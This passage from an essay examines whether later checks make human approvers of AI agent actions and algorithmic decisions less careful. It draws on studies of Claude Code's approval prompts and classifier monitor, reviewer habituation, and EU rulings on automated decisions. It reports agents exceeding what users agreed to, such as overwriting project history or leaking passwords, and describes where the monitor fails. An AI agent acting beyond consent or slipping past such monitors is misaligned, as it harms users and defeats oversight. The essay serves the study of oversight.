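| Undo function | Restores the old number, once somebody notices | Has no effect on the bank |
| Audit log | Records who approved the change | Records who approved the payment |

A log helps correct mistakes only if somebody reads it and acts on it. An undo function also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and even then it may not work. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are, concludes that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. The system must have kept the earlier state, have the authority to restore it, and be able to do so without destroying later work. The action must also have had no irreversible effects elsewhere.

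The only safeguard after an approval may be a log of what the AI agent did, even if the approver assumes that someone can repair her mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action, and one clearly described a way for affected people to challenge a wrong action. Companies may have safeguards that they don't describe in public, so these counts can't show how many systems lack them.

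Some designers have already reduced the first check because a later one exists. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software and running commands on a developer's computer, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer mode that lets the agent edit project files without approval, since developers can review the edits later through version control, software that keeps earlier states of the files. A second AI model, the classifier, checks riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the developer.

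### How many bad requests people catch

The largest of these tests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

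Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the human check with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage. If so, they were treating the test environment as a safeguard, and developers protecting their own files might catch more harmful actions.

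Some bad approvals happen because the prompt leaves out what the approver needs to know. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked harmless, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data.

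| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

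Volunteers who saw only the short description could have read every word and still approved the file. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from rearranging those facts was smaller and, after adjustment, could have been zero.

People can also feel confident when they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't catch, and participants were warned in the instructions that those checks covered only the basics. In the first round, participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed it. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8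 minutes on tasks where they fixed it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed records of an agent's work missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic once reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and now puts the figure at 97%. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. Many may well do so, but users who read carefully would also approve most requests when nearly all of them are safe.

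Suppose that 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous. A perfect approver would approve 99.9% of them all, while someone who approves every request would approve 100%. A person who approves 97% refuses 300 requests, which could include all ten dangerous ones but would probably include none if she refused at random. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or its users may have grown careless.

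Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, but a developer can reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently. To measure how many bad requests people catch, a researcher has to use requests already known to be bad.

People who approve AI actions may catch few errors because they expect a later check to catch what they miss. But they may also trust a machine's output too much even when no check follows, which is called automation bias. They may stop noticing prompts that look alike, or have too many to read. Or they may have learned from experience that the agent is usually right. A low catch rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

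| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Expecting a later check | Tell only some approvers that a monitor or colleague will check what they approve |
| Automation bias | Attribute the same request to an AI agent or to a human assistant |
| Repetition | Place the same bad request, at random, after five prompts or after fifty |
| Volume | Spread the same prompts over one hour or three |
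| Earned trust | Give approvers an agent that has made few mistakes so far, or one that has made many |

In Anthropic's test, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later safeguards stayed the same throughout, so they can't easily explain the drop. Repetition or tiredness could explain it, and so could differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

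Some people stop reading approval prompts when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

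When reviewers approve more over time, it is particularly hard to tell whether repetition has made them less careful or the AI has earned their trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. By contrast, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell as the months passed.

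Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than trust does, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But a reviewer who approves code has less to comment on than one who asks for changes, so comments could fall even if everyone read as carefully as before. The agents also received updates during the period, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. At the start, reviewers approved the agents' code less often than human code, so they don't seem to have begun with a bias in favour of machines.

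These reviewers are also one of the safeguards an approver may be counting on. A developer might approve an agent's edits because a colleague will read them later, but that colleague may be reading less each month.

### Whether the safeguards themselves make people relax

None of these experiments gave a later check or an undo function to some approvers but not others, so they can't show whether such safeguards make people less careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people who review AI suggestions also apply to people who oversee an agent's actions. The remaining evidence is mostly people's accounts of their own habits.

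Software practitioners' own accounts give some support to the idea that people approve AI actions less carefully when other safeguards are in place. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Three interviewees paid less attention to approval prompts when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. In the survey, 82% of those who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled environment, and 55% said the same when safeguards limited risky actions.

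Being more willing to approve requests doesn't necessarily mean checking them less carefully. Even a person who reads every request closely should approve more of them in a sandbox, where the same action can do less harm. The interviewees' remarks about attention are therefore more relevant than the survey percentages, but they come from three people. Another interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable, but was still wary of requests to delete files and preferred to delete them personally.

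Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully read the agent's code afterwards, and so provided their own later check, the figure was 61%, compared with 67% among the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, so this indirect evidence gives no sign that a later check made developers less careful at the approval prompts.

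This comparison doesn't rule out the effect, because careful people are probably careful at both stages, which could hide any drop in care at the first. Reading the code also isn't a full second check on the action, because an agent that opens a file of passwords may leave no trace of that in the program it writes.

Wu and colleagues also compared how much freedom developers gave their agents with the safeguards they used, and none of the 110 comparisons was significant. The two should have risen together if developers gave agents more freedom because they had built protections around them. However, developers of systems whose failure could injure someone reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Their employers may have more checks later in the process, or these developers may use agents more, but the survey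 data can't show which explanation is right.

According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants could write rules in advance about what the agent was allowed to do. They chose "ask" for most of these rules, which left the decision to an approval prompt later in the day. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the request. The rules blocked fewer of these actions than requiring approval for each action or having an AI model review them.

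The people who chose "ask" were relying on their own later check, which was weak. They resemble a first decision-maker who expects a thorough review that never takes place. But they may have had good reasons to wait, since a request is easier to judge once its details are known. A study could show that expecting a prompt made the rules worse only if it included a second group who had to write rules knowing that no prompts would come later.

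A small change to Anthropic's test would show whether people approve actions less carefully when they expect a later check. The company could tell half of the testers, truthfully, that the classifier will check whatever they approve, and tell the others that their approval is final. If the first half refused fewer of the dangerous commands, knowing about the later check would be the cause, because the prompts would otherwise be the same. The company could also vary whether the agent's changes are easy to reverse.

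The published figures suggest that if the testers had known about the classifier and stopped reading altogether, only six more dangerous commands would have got through. The classifier alone let 116 of the 1,053 through. The testers refused six of those, so the two together would have let 110 through.

Approving actions less carefully is riskier for some kinds of mistake than others, however. Anthropic also tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users can tell what they agreed to better than any monitor can, so their attention is most useful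 for checking whether an action goes beyond that, which is where this safeguard is weakest.

### When less checking is reasonable

Reading a request takes time, and some mistakes do little harm. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the fullest and best-arranged display spent about 17 seconds longer on each request than people with the short description, and their approval rate for unsafe requests was 31 percentage points lower. Suppose an approver handles 200 requests a day, one of which is unsafe. The extra reading would take her about 57 minutes a day and prevent, on average, 0.31 bad approvals. It would save time overall only if a bad approval took more than about three hours to fix.

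By that standard, she should spend 17 extra seconds on a large payment but not on a change that version control can reverse in two minutes. But the two-minute figure assumes that she notices the mistake. If she notices only half of these mistakes, and each one she misses causes ten hours of trouble, the average loss is about five hours per mistake and the extra reading is worthwhile.

(The sum ignores the safe requests that she would refuse by mistake. It also assumes that she would catch a rare unsafe request as often as the volunteers did when half of their requests were unsafe, which is optimistic.)

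Developers seem to pay more attention when the stakes are higher. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain more control over the computer. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, but 21% still often did so. For requests to access the internet and outside services, 36% often gave approval without looking closely. An agent could use that access to leak a password, and an undo function could not make the password secret again.

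### How far approvers resemble jurors and inspectors

An approver shares responsibility with others, as a juror does. The agent proposed paying the forger, a company built the agent, and perhaps a monitor let the payment through, so the owner can tell herself that her click was only one step among several. But feeling less responsible wouldn't prove that she read the prompt less carefully, just as it wouldn't prove that a juror was less careful.

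Approvers also learn little about their own mistakes. If a monitor silently blocks a payment that the owner approved, she may never find out she was wrong, just as a junior doctor may never hear about a fracture that a radiologist catches. Feedback seems to help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had really performed, participants fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. But everyone received the results, so practice could explain some or all of the rise.

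Any such effect may also fade quickly. When a hidden defect came directly after a task in which the automated checks had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they fit what participants said in Dissanayake and colleagues' earlier interviews. One started checking again after an AI system cited a nonexistent article, and another had stopped examining the system's work once it seemed to be doing a good job.

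In other ways the comparison is poor. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day, so she is far more exposed to habit and fatigue than a juror, who makes one grave decision and may remember it for years. Unlike a juror, she may also have a stake in the outcome, because she may be the one who suffers if the agent deletes the wrong files.

Approvers also rarely have a particular reviewer in mind. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 21% of developers relied on another developer to review the agent's code and 20% logged or audited what the agent did, although half required an extra human review for high-risk changes. Without a known reviewer, an approver has nobody to be embarrassed in front of and nobody to leave the work to, so both of the usual effects of later review should be weak for many approvers.

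A person who approves an AI agent's action is more like a second inspector than a first, because the agent has already done the work and its proposal looks finished. Second inspectors, such as the students who checked circuit boards after a robot, missed more defects. Approvers could therefore be careless even if they believed that no other safeguard followed.

### Making approvers answer for their approvals

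In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether making people accountable reduces automation bias. Participants carried out simulated flight tasks with a computerised aid that sometimes failed. Some missed a problem because the aid hadn't mentioned it, and others followed the aid's advice when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Both errors were less common among participants who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

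This agrees with the wider research on accountability and also suggests that people need to know what they are answering for. Anthropic's testers knew someone was evaluating them but didn't know the evaluation covered their approvals, and nearly nine in ten let the dangerous command through. None of the 2026 experiments compared approvers who would have to justify their approvals with approvers who wouldn't, so the older result still needs to be tested with AI agents.

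Accountability can make people try harder without making them better at the task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. They base this on earlier research about automation and report no data of their own. Skill mattered in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, an approver who has let agents write her code for years may read a request carefully and still miss what is wrong with it.

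How reviewers are held accountable also matters. Yu and colleagues propose that teams flag long unbroken runs of approvals by one reviewer and have someone recheck that work. A reviewer could avoid the flag by occasionally refusing a harmless request. If the team instead plants dangerous requests that it can safely intercept, and tells the reviewer which ones she approved, she can improve her record only by noticing them.

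## Whether a right of appeal thins the human check on algorithmic decisions

An official who approves a bad recommendation usually harms somebody else, who may have a right to appeal, whereas a developer who approves a bad command may lose her own files. Suppose software at a benefits office marks a claim as probably fraudulent and recommends stopping the payments, and an official reads the screen and confirms. She may look less closely because the claimant can appeal, or more closely because an appeal could show that she was wrong. Banks, employers and online platforms have similar arrangements for refusing loans, dismissing workers and removing posts.

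### Where European law puts the human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans decisions made about a person solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on that person. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In those cases the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than the right to human intervention. An employee who reopens the file and confirms the result has intervened, but may not have answered any of the person's objections.

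Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and its right to contest them rarely help the same person. A claimant can't use Article 22 to contest a decision that an official really made, because the article doesn't apply. If the decision is fully automated under one of the exceptions, she can contest it, but there was no earlier human check that the prospect of an appeal could have weakened. When an official's decision can be appealed, the right of appeal usually comes from another law, such as a country's rules on benefits or unfair dismissal.

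The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide on benefits, credit and dismissal. Article 14, which governs the first decision, requires companies to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Westbrook and colleagues hardly ever saw this kind of independent double check on hospital wards.

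Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation afterwards to explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. She could use these reasons in an appeal, but Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision.

Article 14 isn't yet in force for these systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for AI used in benefits, credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

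The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, doesn't require a human to take part in the first decision. A platform can remove a post automatically, though it must tell the poster why and whether it used automation. Under Article 20, the poster has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't decide the complaint by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. A moderator who checks a machine's recommendation can therefore face review whether she removes the post or leaves it up.

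| Rule | First decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bans solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Where an exception applies, a right to human intervention and to contest |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person must be able to oversee and override the system | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing | A right to an explanation |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | No human required | A free complaint, which the platform can't decide by automation alone |
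| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Nothing | Access to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform |

Article 22's ban doesn't apply to decisions with real human involvement, which gives companies a reason to include a person in the first decision even if that person does nothing useful. Judges have therefore had to decide what counts as real involvement.

### A score that settles the matter

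In the SCHUFA case, the human worked for a different company from the one that ran the algorithm. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of a woman known as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly described its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

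The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

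This test measures how much the score influences decisions, but it shows little about how carefully the bank's staff work. An employee who studied every application and found that low scorers were nearly always bad risks would produce the same record as one who never opened a file. The court didn't have to decide between these explanations, because an applicant needs to know how SCHUFA scored her in either case. The high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

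The ruling also addressed how closely courts can review a regulator's decision. OQ had complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. SCHUFA argued that a court could check only whether he had handled it properly. The CJEU held that his decision was open to full judicial review, which is closer to fresh review than to deferential review. A commissioner who knows this can't count on a court upholding a decision based on a thin investigation just because the procedure was correct.

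In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court added that people in OQ's position can demand an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

### The risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam courts came closer to examining what the human checkers did. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, and two employees of its risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*. The court relied largely on Uber's own description, and EU Law Analysis (2021) connects this to how Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements.

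The appeal court reached a different conclusion in April 2023 for three of the four drivers. Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the company gave no examples or numbers of drivers whose outcome had depended on a conversation with the team after a temporary block. The judges held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation used by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

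The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human intervention plausible, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. An interview is a sensible thing to look for, since a reviewer who talks to the driver can learn something that wasn't in the software's data. But it is a rough sign of care, because an employee could hold an interview after making up his mind, or resolve a case properly from the trip records without calling anybody.

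Because of his better first check, the driver couldn't use the GDPR's right to an explanation to find out how the software had judged him, since the court read that right as covering only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. He notes that Austria's regulator had ordered an explanation in such a case in 2020. Article 86 of the AI Act, which was not in the draft he discusses, should close much of the gap.

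The case is weak evidence that appeals make first checkers careless. Uber had told all four drivers that its decision was final, so its employees had little reason to expect an internal appeal to catch their mistakes. If they approved the software's findings as a formality, workload or trust in the software is a more likely cause. The court also didn't find that they had been careless, only that Uber hadn't proved otherwise. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records that a judge imposed a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023, after Uber was slow to provide the information the court had ordered.

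A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, no human took part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or removed them for low ratings. Uber is appealing. In Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, the company denies ever automating permanent removals and points out that drivers could dispute a suspension.

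The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have looked at these decisions first, because drivers lost their income from one moment to the next and a successful complaint weeks later comes too late to pay last month's rent. The authority's 2025 draft guidance says that a human assessor must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use that power when necessary, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

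In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company would not be barred from fully automating a decision just because a human could make it. If this became law, more people would reach a human only by contesting the result.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green doubts that requiring human oversight of algorithms helps much, even when a person really does review the decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. The policies rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviews suggests that people are bad at this, often following wrong recommendations and overruling right ones.

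Green's larger complaint is that the requirement lets an agency adopt an unreliable system, which it couldn't defend on its own merits, by promising that an official will check each result. When the system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then submit that evidence to public review.

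A right of appeal can serve as the same kind of excuse. The benefits office can defend its software by saying that an official checks every case, and defend the official's hurried checks by saying that claimants can appeal, without any evidence that anyone catches the errors.

The best reply to Green is that officials may be poor checkers partly because they never find out when they were wrong, which they can learn from an appeal. The claimant knows facts that the software lacks and has a strong motive to point them out. She may know, for example, that the second income on her file belongs to someone with the same name. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should supplement rules that govern AI systems in advance with an individual right to contest AI decisions. In the experiments on shared monitoring, people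 stopped slacking when they expected to hear how they had done individually, which also supports the value of feedback.

A right of appeal can make the official who signed a decision more careful only if she learns the result while she still remembers the case. Often the result doesn't even change what her employer does. From 2015, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's government used averaged tax data to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in benefits. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in a higher tribunal, but it kept using averages for about two more years. The claimants whose cases he heard won, while others who had received the same kind of letter paid the money claimed.

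Appeals also give lopsided feedback, because an official may hear about a payment she wrongly stopped but not about one she wrongly let continue. If she learns only from appeals, she will learn to approve doubtful claims. That may be good where the software is too suspicious, but she could avoid ever being overturned by approving every claim.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

Agencies and companies sometimes cite a low reversal rate as proof that their first decisions are sound. Suppose two benefits offices each refuse 1,000 claims. At each office, 100 people appeal and 10 win, so both have a reversal rate of 10%.

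| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal, all of whom win | 10 | 10 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal, all of whom lose | 90 | 90 |
| Reversal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 10 | 190 |

Office B makes ten times as many mistakes, but only one in twenty of the people it wrongly refuses files an appeal, compared with half at Office A. The others may not know they can appeal. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know about their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

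In American health insurance, the success rate of appeals looks very different when successful appeals are counted as a share of all refusals. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the US government pays to cover mainly older people, often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. Some insurers use algorithms to help them decide, but a physician or another qualified professional has to review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. KFF, a health policy organisation, published the figures for 2023 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). Insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, which is about 10% of all refusals.

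More than four in five appeals against an insurer's refusals succeed, but appeals overturn fewer than 10% of refusals, or about 0.6% of all decisions. Critics can cite the first figure and the insurer the other two, but none of them measures the error rate of the first check. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, which raises the success rate. Doctors also send missing records with an appeal, so the first reviewer may have been right based on the file she had. The figures also leave out treatments that the insurer approved by mistake.

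To learn how good the first check is, someone has to examine decisions that nobody contested. The inspector general of the US health department examined 250 refusals picked at random from one week in June 2019, including those that patients had not contested, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The figure leaves out mistaken approvals and doesn't show whether algorithms contributed to the refusals.

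Even a perfect audit wouldn't show whether the right of appeal made reviewers less careful, because all these refusals could be appealed. Neither the European rulings nor the Medicare figures compare first reviewers whose decisions can be appealed with those whose decisions are final. The Digital Services Act may allow that comparison, because it exempts small companies from the complaint rules until they grow. A researcher could plant the same wrong recommendations before and after a platform loses the exemption, though other duties begin at the same time.

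The simple model of the judge suggests that the effect would be small where few people appeal. Suppose an official minds an uncorrected mistake at 10, as the judge did, and appeals reverse 12% of her wrong refusals. If she minds being reversed at 4, the right of appeal lowers her stake in being right from 10 to about 9.3. If she minds it at 16, her stake rises to about 10.7. Neither change is likely to alter her habits much. But an appeal system this weak can offset only a small drop in her care. If she would catch 90% of the software's wrong recommendations without a right of appeal, the benefit of appeals disappears once she catches fewer than about 88.6%.

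An official may also overestimate how many mistakes appeals correct, because the success rate of appeals leaves out people who never appealed. If she hears that four appeals in five succeed, she could reasonably conclude that the system corrects its mistakes, and relax far more than the share of mistakes actually corrected would justify.
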